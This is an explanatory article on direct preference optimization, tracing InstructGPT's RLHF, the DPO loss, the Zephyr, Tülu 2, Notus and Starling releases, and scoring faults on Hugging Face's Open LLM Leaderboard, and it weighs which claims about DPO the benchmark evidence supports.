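# Open leaderboards and community fine-tunes as evidence about alignment methods

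## Preference tuning, leaderboards and the claim that DPO works

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers. A person or another model has marked one answer in each pair as better, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Researchers at Stanford introduced DPO in May 2023 as a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3 into an assistant. By the end of that year, hobbyists, companies and academic groups were releasing DPO-trained models. Some of these were climbing public leaderboards, which many people took as proof that the method works. But "works" can mean several things, and a leaderboard position is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

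### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. It is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the standard fix. The team, at OpenAI, wanted an aligned model, by which they meant one that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they called the result InstructGPT.

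InstructGPT's training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. They then used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number, to score the preferred answer higher. In the last stage, InstructGPT generated answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted InstructGPT's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its SFT starting point, because a model that drifts too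 far starts producing answers that score high due to the reward model's mistakes.

This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in this case with PPO. It is one form of preference tuning, which is any training that uses preference pairs to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The effect was large enough that the contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

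Small groups had trouble copying OpenAI's PPO training. Ouyang and colleagues reported that PPO training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, a modest amount for OpenAI at under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. But a group that starts from a downloaded model does no pretraining, so its natural comparison is with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which took 4.9 petaflop/s-days.

Memory was a harder limit, because PPO normally holds four models at once: the model being trained, a "critic" that estimates how much reward an answer will earn, the reward model, and a frozen copy of the SFT model used to compute the penalty. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that full PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 220 gigabytes, while a high-end A100 graphics processor had 80 at the time. They called PPO "infeasible to use for most practitioners".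 *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts differently, excluding memory for intermediate results, and estimates 280 gigabytes for PPO and 126 for SFT.

Santacroce and colleagues at Microsoft got around the memory limit by training small add-on matrices in place of the full weights, which let them run PPO on a single processor. Generating fresh answers then took more than 90% of the time per example, and on questions from the StackExchange forums the PPO model learned to repeat itself, despite several attempts to stop it. Zheng, Dou and Gao (2023) wrote in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that stable RLHF training "has still been a puzzle" and named the cost of trial and error as a barrier to research. Preference data was also expensive. In *RLHF progress*, a late-2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Nathan Lambert,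 a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who worked on several early DPO models, put the price of a sufficiently general dataset in the order of millions of dollars. So most open models that their makers called "aligned" in mid-2023 had gone through only SFT, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects hidden quality to visible choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

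$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Only the gap counts: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. OpenAI's reward model rests on this rule. So do the scores on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes; there the things under comparison are whole models, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other.

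Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal that RLHF already had:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the answers that the model being trained gives to them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The goal is to earn reward while staying close to the reference model.

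This problem has an exact solution, which other researchers had found earlier:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to one. There are far too many possible answers to compute that sum in practice, so the formula had been of little direct use.

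Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Since the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, the term cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two language models and no reward model. Training then means choosing $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising

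$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average now runs over a fixed set of preference pairs. The quantity $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of an answer: positive if the model in training gives the answer more probability than the reference model does, negative if it gives less.

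*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used $\beta = 0.1$ to train the first widely noticed DPO model. With that value, suppose the log-ratio for the chosen answer in one pair is +1 partway through training, so the model gives that answer about 2.7 times the probability the reference model gives it. The log-ratio for the rejected answer is −2, so the model gives it about a seventh of the reference probability. The margin is 0.1 × (1 − (−2)) = 0.3. The modelled chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.3), about 57%, and the loss is −log 0.57, about 0.55. The model has improved on this pair, because at the start of training both log-ratios were zero, the modelled preference was 50% and the loss was 0.69. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the largest effect on the weights, and a pair's effect shrinks as its margin grows.

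The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 therefore also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55, even though the chosen answer has become less likely than it was before training. Lambert shows this happening in a real DPO run on a small model, where the margin widened while the probability of the chosen answers could still fall.

DPO appeals to small groups because it needs no critic or separate reward model, and the model being trained doesn't have to generate any text. Each training step compares the probabilities that two models give to two stored answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* puts the memory for one trainable model and one frozen copy at about 140 gigabytes at 7 billion parameters, half the figure for PPO. According to Interconnects, the loss takes four to six lines of code.

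DPO and PPO have the same goal and, under the Bradley–Terry model, the same ideal solution, but they use different data. PPO scores new answers from the current model throughout training, whereas DPO uses only pairs that have already been collected. The derivation doesn't establish which method gets closer to the ideal solution with a real dataset, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### Open weights and public scores

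When DPO appeared, the other things people needed to fine-tune models themselves were already available. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that pretraining produced, anybody with enough hardware can download the model, train it further and publish the result. People usually do this on the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models and datasets. It now hosts over three million models, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that users increasingly make derivatives such as fine-tuned models instead of only downloading other people's. The company also maintains a free training library with DPO built in. The quick start in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* runs DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, so a newcomer needs no raters of their own. The resulting models, whether made by hobbyists or companies,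 are called community fine-tunes.

With so many models available, people used public scores to compare them. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open models by their average score on several fixed tests, in which every model answers the same questions with known answers. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use a judge model, usually GPT-4 in 2023, to grade or compare answers to open-ended prompts. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models.

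These rankings favoured DPO for a reason unrelated to its quality. Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, expected to see more DPO models than any other kind because the method is so easy to implement and scale. If most entrants use one method, it will fill many of the top places even if it is no better than the alternatives. Rankings also omit DPO runs that failed and PPO runs that were too expensive for anyone to attempt.

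### Four claims behind "DPO works"

People who said in late 2023 that DPO works could have meant any of these:

1. DPO trains stably and cheaply.
2. DPO improves on the SFT model it starts from.
3. DPO equals or beats PPO.
4. DPO makes models more honest and safer.

Each needs its own kind of evidence, and Rafailov and colleagues had offered much more for some than for others.

The paper that introduced DPO described it as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" and reported good results with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats its stability as settled. Chat models proved harder to tune. By Lambert's account, it took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings, and much of the solution was a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.0000005, some 600 times smaller than a common default. Once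 Zephyr's settings were public, Lambert's team reused them on a model ten times the size, and their first run succeeded. That kind of replication is better evidence about DPO's stability and compute needs than any score.

A model's final rank cannot show whether DPO improved on SFT unless its score before DPO is also known. Rafailov and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison and found a clear gain on one narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts. When each model's summaries were compared with those of the same PPO-trained model, human raters preferred the DPO model's 58% of the time and the SFT model's 43% of the time.

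The 58% is also their most direct evidence that DPO can beat PPO. When GPT-4 separately compared each model's summaries to human-written ones, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. These margins are small, and they changed with the wording of the judge's instructions. In the head-to-head comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary 54% of the time if the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% if it did not. For dialogue, the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than an untuned base model, so they used a stand-in for PPO, the best of 128 sampled answers according to a reward model. None of the models in the paper had more than 6 billion parameters.

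The open releases that followed could not settle the comparison either, because they changed the base model and the data along with the method. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, from December 2023, attributes the breakthrough DPO models to data and the search for good settings, and calls the existing comparisons with PPO inconclusive. Lambert argued more bluntly in a later lecture that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, and that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

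Rafailov and colleagues tested honesty and safety very little. One of their datasets held conversations that raters had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the evaluation asked GPT-4 only how helpful the answers were. The mathematics does not guarantee either property, since $r$ stands for whatever the raters rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues had assessed honesty and safety separately, with mixed results. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarisation (21% of the time against 41%). It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, no less when the prompt did not, and much more when the prompt asked for toxicity. One round of training can thus make a model more pleasing to its raters, more truthful and easier to misuse. Tunstall and colleagues stated that they had trained Zephyr for helpfulness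 and had not considered safety.

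## Model releases that made the case for DPO

Two open model releases in the autumn of 2023, Zephyr-7B and Tülu 2, did the most to persuade people that DPO works. In slides for a 2024 lecture, Lambert, who had worked on both, put Zephyr under the heading "DPO works" and Tülu 2 under "DPO scales". In a release like these, a team publishes a model, describes its training and reports its scores next to those of other models. This can show that a good result is possible with a training method, but without a control it can't show how much the method contributed. The Zephyr and Tülu 2 teams also published scores from before DPO, which makes it possible to estimate DPO's contribution.

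### How Hugging Face trained Zephyr

Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B in October 2023. Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral-7B, which they considered the best 7-billion-parameter base model. They first applied SFT using UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. A model trained on the full set made capitalization errors and tended to begin answers by pointing out that it had no personal experiences, even when the question was about cleaning a car. They corrected the capitalization and removed unhelpful replies, which left about 200,000 conversations.

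The second stage was DPO on *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a new dataset from a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University. The group gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including TruthfulQA, which is also a test used to rank models. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat-70B to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score.

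No human rated the answers in the dataset. To check GPT-4's ratings, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 33% because the students could also call a tie. The students agreed with each other slightly less often, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as another student.

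Hugging Face's team turned the scores into preference pairs by taking the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. They trained for three epochs (passes through the data) at their unusually low learning rate. Runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. Zephyr still depended on other companies' RLHF, since GPT-4 had supplied the scores and RLHF-trained models had written some of the answers.

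### How good were Zephyr's scores?

The team relied mainly on two chat benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a model answers 160 opening and follow-up questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 questions, and its score is its win rate, the share of its answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Llama-2-Chat-70B at 6.86, but was slightly behind on AlpacaEval, at 90.60% against 92.66%. Llama-2-Chat-70B has ten times as many parameters, and Meta had trained it with RLHF on a large and expensive collection of human preferences. It was also the best-known open RLHF model, so a few hours of DPO on machine-made labels seemed to have matched industrial-scale RLHF.

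Zephyr's lead over Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench is less surprising given the other scores that Tunstall and colleagues list. Mistral AI's own chat model, which had the same base as Zephyr and no preference tuning, had already scored 6.84. Two larger models trained only with SFT, Vicuna-33B and WizardLM-70B, scored 7.12 and 7.71. So a model could beat Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench without preference tuning, and Zephyr's base model accounted for most of its score.

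The near-tie on AlpacaEval did not hold up either. The benchmark did not specify a version of GPT-4 at the time, so the judge could change from month to month. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) used one fixed version for all its scores. Zephyr scored 86.3% and Llama-2-Chat-70B scored 94.5%. Even the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, which is about Zephyr's size and also trained with RLHF, scored slightly higher than Zephyr, at 87.3%.

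Tunstall and colleagues also compared Zephyr with Xwin-LM-7B, one of the few open models trained with PPO. Zephyr scored higher on both MT-Bench (7.34 to 6.19) and AlpacaEval (90.60% to 87.83%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO versus PPO, because Xwin-LM started from Llama 2, an older and weaker base than Mistral-7B, and used different data. According to Lambert's slides, Xwin-LM's makers gave no details of their training and published no paper. Zephyr's SFT model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench before any DPO, already above Xwin-LM's score.

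### What DPO added to Zephyr

The best evidence in the Zephyr paper comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one training stage at a time. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in four ways, shown here alongside the released model.

| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
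| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| Released Zephyr (three epochs of DPO) | 7.34 | 90.60% |

DPO could not replace SFT. Without SFT, the model never properly learned the conversation format, and it would answer a question and then keep printing empty turns.

The third row is the most useful control because it tests whether any further training on UltraFeedback's good answers would help. When the team trained the SFT model to imitate the top-rated answers, both scores fell. Using the same dataset for DPO raised MT-Bench by 0.36, so the model benefited from comparing good answers with worse ones rather than from the good answers alone.

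The size of the gain is much less certain. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that DPO gave "a large increase in both benchmarks", yet one epoch raised the AlpacaEval win rate by only 0.42 points, and the error on each win rate was about 1.2. The released model gained more, 0.70 on MT-Bench and about five points on AlpacaEval, but the team had tried one to three epochs of each stage and released the combination with the highest MT-Bench score. In Interconnects, Lambert wrote that differences of this size on MT-Bench are often thought to be noise, and that research labs commonly go with the highest score. Choosing a model by its benchmark score tends to make that score a little too high.

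Hugging Face also published the training log in the model card for *zephyr-7b-beta*. On preference pairs kept out of training, the DPO loss fell from its starting value of 0.69 to about 0.50 early in the first epoch, then climbed to 0.75 by the end. By its own training objective, the released Zephyr was therefore worse on new pairs than the SFT model it started from. It still ranked about 78% of those pairs correctly, but it was so confident in its wrong rankings that they greatly increased the loss. The chosen answers had also become much less likely than under the SFT model, which the DPO loss allows.

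Zephyr overfit its training data, and Tunstall and colleagues were surprised that this did not hurt its chat scores. The points it gained in the second and third epochs therefore did not come from predicting GPT-4's preferences more accurately. Longer training may have pushed the model further towards a style that GPT-4 rewards, though the log doesn't show whether it did.

GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the results. Lambert suggested that this could count as a "hard-to-measure form of eval contamination", and Tunstall and colleagues named the use of GPT-4 as a judge as their main limitation. If GPT-4 tends to rate a certain kind of answer highly, DPO on its labels will train the model to produce such answers, and they will score well on the benchmark. A higher score is then good evidence that DPO fits a model to its labels, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the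 answers.

### Tülu 2 and the "DPO era"

A month after Zephyr, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released the Tülu 2 family of models. Ivison and colleagues started from Llama 2 at three sizes and trained each model with SFT on about 326,000 examples. They then applied DPO with Zephyr's settings and its preference data, UltraFeedback. Each DPO model started from the SFT model of the same size, so the difference between the two is the effect of DPO on UltraFeedback.

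| Size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | MMLU | TydiQA | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 50.4 → 50.7 | 46.4 → 44.5 | +15% |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 53.2 → 39.7 | +37% |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 53.6 → 35.8 | +40% |

DPO raised Tulu 2's AlpacaEval scores by 8.5 to 11.2 points at all three model sizes. Three gains that large, all judged by the same version of GPT-4, are better evidence that DPO raises judged chat scores than anything in the Zephyr paper. The 70B DPO model scored 7.89 on MT-Bench, the highest of any open model at the time.

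The other results were weaker. At 7 billion parameters, AlpacaEval rose by 11 points but MT-Bench did not rise at all, although GPT-4 was the judge in both. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, hardly moved. TydiQA, which tests reading comprehension in several languages, fell by almost 18 points at the largest size, which Ivison and colleagues attribute to training data that were mostly in English. That fall lowered the 70B model's average over seven tests from 73.8 without DPO to 72.1 with it, even though this was the model that showed that "DPO scales". Answers also grew longer, and judge models tend to give higher scores to long answers.

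Zephyr and the smallest Tülu 2 model are about the same size and had the same DPO data and nearly identical DPO settings, but after DPO, Zephyr scored about 7.3 on MT-Bench and the Tülu 2 model scored 6.3. That gap is larger than any gain from DPO in either project. It comes from the base model and the SFT data, so comparing the two models' leaderboard scores reveals nothing about the effect of DPO.

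Soon after the release, Lambert published an account of how the team made its choices for the 70B run. The first epoch of DPO added five points on AlpacaEval and the second added four. The third added very little, and the team kept it "for mostly vibes reasons". They completed only one run at that size, so they didn't know how much the scores would vary between runs. Lambert also doubted that small gains on tests judged by GPT-4 meant the models were changing in the way the team wanted.

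A year later, in *Tülu 3*, a post announcing the next version, Lambert recalled that Zephyr, Tülu 2 and a few others had started a "DPO era" once the lower learning rate was known. Christopher Manning, one of the Stanford researchers who introduced DPO, thanked him for "saving DPO". DPO's reputation improved between May and October 2023 because a few people found one good setting, though its mathematics had not changed. Before that, a survey of releases would have made DPO look like a failure. PPO, which was harder to tune, may have had the same problem for longer.

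The new reputation lasted. Lambert wrote in the same post that preference tuning had been a basic requirement for a good model since late 2023, and that UltraFeedback was arguably still the best open dataset for it. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the standard open recipe of 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some open models, such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, still used DPO in 2025. By then it was one stage among several, so their final scores are even weaker evidence about DPO than Zephyr's were.

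### Smaller releases

Zephyr's success encouraged many others to try its recipe. On 1 December 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, released Notus-7B. The release comes close to a controlled experiment, because Notus-7B started from the same SFT model as Zephyr and used the same training recipe, with only the preference pairs changed.

While browsing UltraFeedback, Argilla's staff noticed answers with a scathing critique but an overall score of 10, the maximum. They narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Tunstall and colleagues had described choosing the answer with the highest mean score, but Argilla found that Zephyr's pairs used the overall score from the critiques, so some of the "chosen" answers were bad. Argilla switched to the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings, which changed the chosen answer for around 30,000 of the 63,000 prompts, according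 to *Introducing Notus*.

Although almost half of the preferred answers had been replaced, Notus scored about the same as Zephyr. It got 7.30 on MT-Bench to Zephyr's 7.34, and 91.42% on AlpacaEval to Zephyr's 90.60%, which is within the margin of error. Perhaps many of the replaced answers were nearly as good as the new ones, so that DPO training had much the same effect with both sets. Or Notus may have been better in ways the benchmarks could not detect. One run of each model is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but there was little sign in the scores of a fault in the data.

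Argilla's release table also mistakenly lists the 70B Tülu 2 model's MT-Bench score as 6.29, which is the 7B model's score. The correct score, 7.89, would have put the 70B model well ahead of Notus.

Other releases showed that DPO did not guarantee a high score. Intel's neural-chat-7b-v3-1 was trained with SFT and DPO, like Zephyr. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, lists it at 6.84 on MT-Bench and 84.53% on AlpacaEval. Both scores are well below Zephyr's, and the MT-Bench score only equals that of Mistral AI's chat model, which had no preference tuning.

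Starling-7B was a success for reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Researchers at Berkeley released it in November 2023 after training it with a separate reward model and an algorithm related to PPO. Their preference dataset, Nectar, was much larger than UltraFeedback, with 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million comparisons according to The Decoder. GPT-4 again supplied the labels. Starling scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, higher than every model except OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Lambert's slides present it as one of "plenty of models" showing that reinforcement learning outperforms DPO.

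But Starling is no better evidence that reinforcement learning beats DPO than Zephyr is for the opposite. Starling started from OpenChat 3.5, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B that had already scored 7.81 on MT-Bench, well above the finished Zephyr. Reinforcement learning added 0.28 on MT-Bench and about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval, while DPO had added 0.70 and about five points to Zephyr's weaker starting model. Starling therefore finished with the higher scores, although Zephyr improved more. Neither comparison is fair, because gains get harder to make near the top of the scale and the two teams used different data.

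When they released UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues also used it to train a reward model, then applied PPO to UltraLM-13B, an older model based on the first Llama. Its average win rate on three chat benchmarks, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. The reward model also drew on other preference datasets, so this is not a clean test of PPO against DPO, but it suggests that UltraFeedback deserved some of the credit that people gave to DPO after Zephyr.

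CapybaraHermes, another release from Argilla, shows how a real before-and-after gain can still mislead. The company took OpenHermes-2.5, a popular SFT model built on Mistral-7B, and preference-tuned it on a mix of about 7,000 pairs. Argilla's *CapybaraHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B* gives scores for both models on four suites of tests with fixed answers:

| Test suite | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
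| AGIEval | 42.75 | 43.80 | 1.05 |
| GPT4All | 72.99 | 73.35 | 0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.99 | 57.07 | 4.08 |
| BigBench | 40.94 | 42.44 | 1.50 |

The average rose from 52.42 to 54.16, but TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model favours true answers over popular misconceptions, supplied 4.08 of the 6.99 points gained across the four suites. Without it, the average gain is just under one point, so the overall average may overstate the improvement in general ability.

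A single suite can also decide which model ranks higher. In Argilla's table, Mistral AI's second chat model has a higher average than CapybaraHermes, at 54.81. It scores lower on AGIEval, GPT4All and BigBench, and leads only because it scored 66.82 on TruthfulQA. On MT-Bench, CapybaraHermes leads by 7.90 to 7.47. Preference tuning had raised its MT-Bench score by 0.13, entirely through better results on follow-up questions, which fits the multi-turn conversations in its training data.

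### Which claims a release can support

Releases best support the first claim, that DPO trains stably and with little compute. The Allen Institute reused Zephyr's recipe on a different base model with different software, and Argilla reported that it "worked out-of-the-box". But both teams replicated DPO only at one learning rate and on versions of one dataset.

The second claim is that DPO improves on SFT. The scores of Zephyr and Tülu 2 before and after DPO support a narrower claim, that DPO on GPT-4's preferences raises the scores GPT-4 gives, usually with little change in knowledge and sometimes with a loss in other skills. None of these releases shows whether DPO equals or beats PPO, a comparison that Ivison and colleagues left to future work.

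The claim about honesty and safety has the least support. Tülu 2 had an encouraging result on a test with prompts designed to draw out hateful text, where DPO cut the 7B model's share of toxic answers from 7.0% to 0.5%. The larger models had little toxicity to begin with. Yet Zephyr, trained with DPO on the same dataset, gave toxic answers to 64% of the prompts. Differences in the base models and SFT data must account for much of that gap, and Hugging Face's team had filtered refusals out of Zephyr's SFT data.

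UltraFeedback was unlikely to teach models safety, because Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included any conversations about it. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, re-scored 500 of UltraFeedback's preference pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the dataset's choice in 73.0% and 74.6% of cases. A model trained to judge safety matched it in only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

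## The Open LLM Leaderboard and its average score

The teams behind Zephyr and Tülu 2 ran their own tests and published the results. For most hobbyists' models, the best-known evidence was an entry on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face did the testing. The company's RLHF team had tried to reproduce other developers' published scores and found it nearly impossible, because many developers gave no code or used whichever prompts suited their model best. So in 2023 the team set up a public leaderboard and tested every model the same way. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, the leaderboard drew more than two million visitors in ten months. It ranked models by their average score over a handful of fixed tests.

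### From submission to rank

Users submitted models from the Hugging Face Hub to a queue. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company usually tested models in order of arrival, on whatever processors its research cluster had free. Every model went through the same version of the Evaluation Harness, a testing program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, and got the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face published the scores with each model's inputs and outputs so that others could check them. If users reported a model as suspect, the word "Flagged" appeared next to its name.

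The leaderboard did not reliably record how developers had trained their models. One category, "chat models (RLHF, DPO, IFT, ...)", combined preference-tuned models with those that had only gone through instruction fine-tuning (IFT), another name for SFT. Hugging Face's score archive lists one model with "DPO" in its name under a different category, for models "fine-tuned on domain-specific datasets". Anyone comparing DPO models with the rest had to infer the training method from names and descriptions.

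### The six tests

From late 2023 until June 2024, the average covered six tests. Most prompts began with a few solved examples that showed the model what kind of answer to give.

| Test | What it asks | Solved examples | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade-school science questions | 25 | Most likely answer, adjusted for length |
| HellaSwag | Which continuation of a scene is plausible | 10 | Most likely answer, adjusted for length |
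| MMLU | Questions in 57 school and professional subjects | 5 | Most likely answer |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 6, the same for every question | Share of probability on true answers |
| Winogrande | Which of two words fits a gap in a sentence | 5 | Most likely answer |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | 5 | Exact match with the correct number |

The model wrote out an answer only for GSM8K. For the other five tests, the harness fed it the possible answers and computed how probable the model found each one. If an answer $a$ to a question $q$ consists of the tokens (words or word fragments) $a_1, \dots, a_n$, its log-likelihood is

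$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. For ARC and HellaSwag, the harness corrected for this by dividing the sum by the answer's length. The model got a point if the correct answer had the highest resulting score.

A model can earn that point without being able to answer the question in conversation. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote", which is not among the options. The model still earns the point because it assigns the correct letter a higher probability than the other three.

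For TruthfulQA, the harness adds up the probabilities the model gives to the true answers and divides the sum by the total for all the true and false answers. A shift in these probabilities can therefore raise the score even if the model's most probable answer stays the same. DPO training shifts the relative probabilities of stored answers, so a higher TruthfulQA score after DPO doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes different answers.

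### How scoring code and prompts changed results

In the leaderboard's early months, when it had only four tests, users noticed that Meta's base model LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face ran MMLU with three programs to find out why. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM, a testing program from Stanford, took the most probable output from the model's whole vocabulary and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter. The leaderboard's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The prompts also differed slightly, such as in whether the word "Choices" came before the options.

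LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the harness. Falcon-40B, another base model, scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%. So LLaMA-65B was well ahead with two of the programs and behind with the third, although the questions and models were the same. EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began retesting all the models.

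Clémentine Fourrier, who maintained the leaderboard, announced its next big change in autumn 2023 (clefourrier, 2023, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*). The update added three tests, GSM8K, Winogrande and DROP, and new runs of more than 2,000 models. DROP asks a model to read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate with the facts in it. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including some that did well on all the other tests.

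Hugging Face's blog post *Open LLM Leaderboard* identifies two faults in the scoring of DROP. If a model answered "10" and then started a new line, the code failed to recognise the 10 as a number, so it did not match the correct answer, which the code had converted to "10.0". The code also cut off every answer at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 became 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. Models that gave a correct whole number and then imitated the next example in the prompt lost marks for the extra words. Hugging Face calculated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples to correct the scores, and removed DROP instead.

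GSM8K had a similar fault but stayed on the leaderboard. The harness cut off a model's answer at the first colon, which penalised models that wrote out long explanations. Hugging Face later found that several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero on GSM8K for this reason but did well on harder maths problems. In the archive, 01.AI's Yi-1.5-34B has an average of 73.5, including 73.2 on GSM8K. Yi-1.5-34B-32K, a version that the company trained further, is within two points of it on the other five tests but scored 0 on GSM8K, so its average is 60.7.

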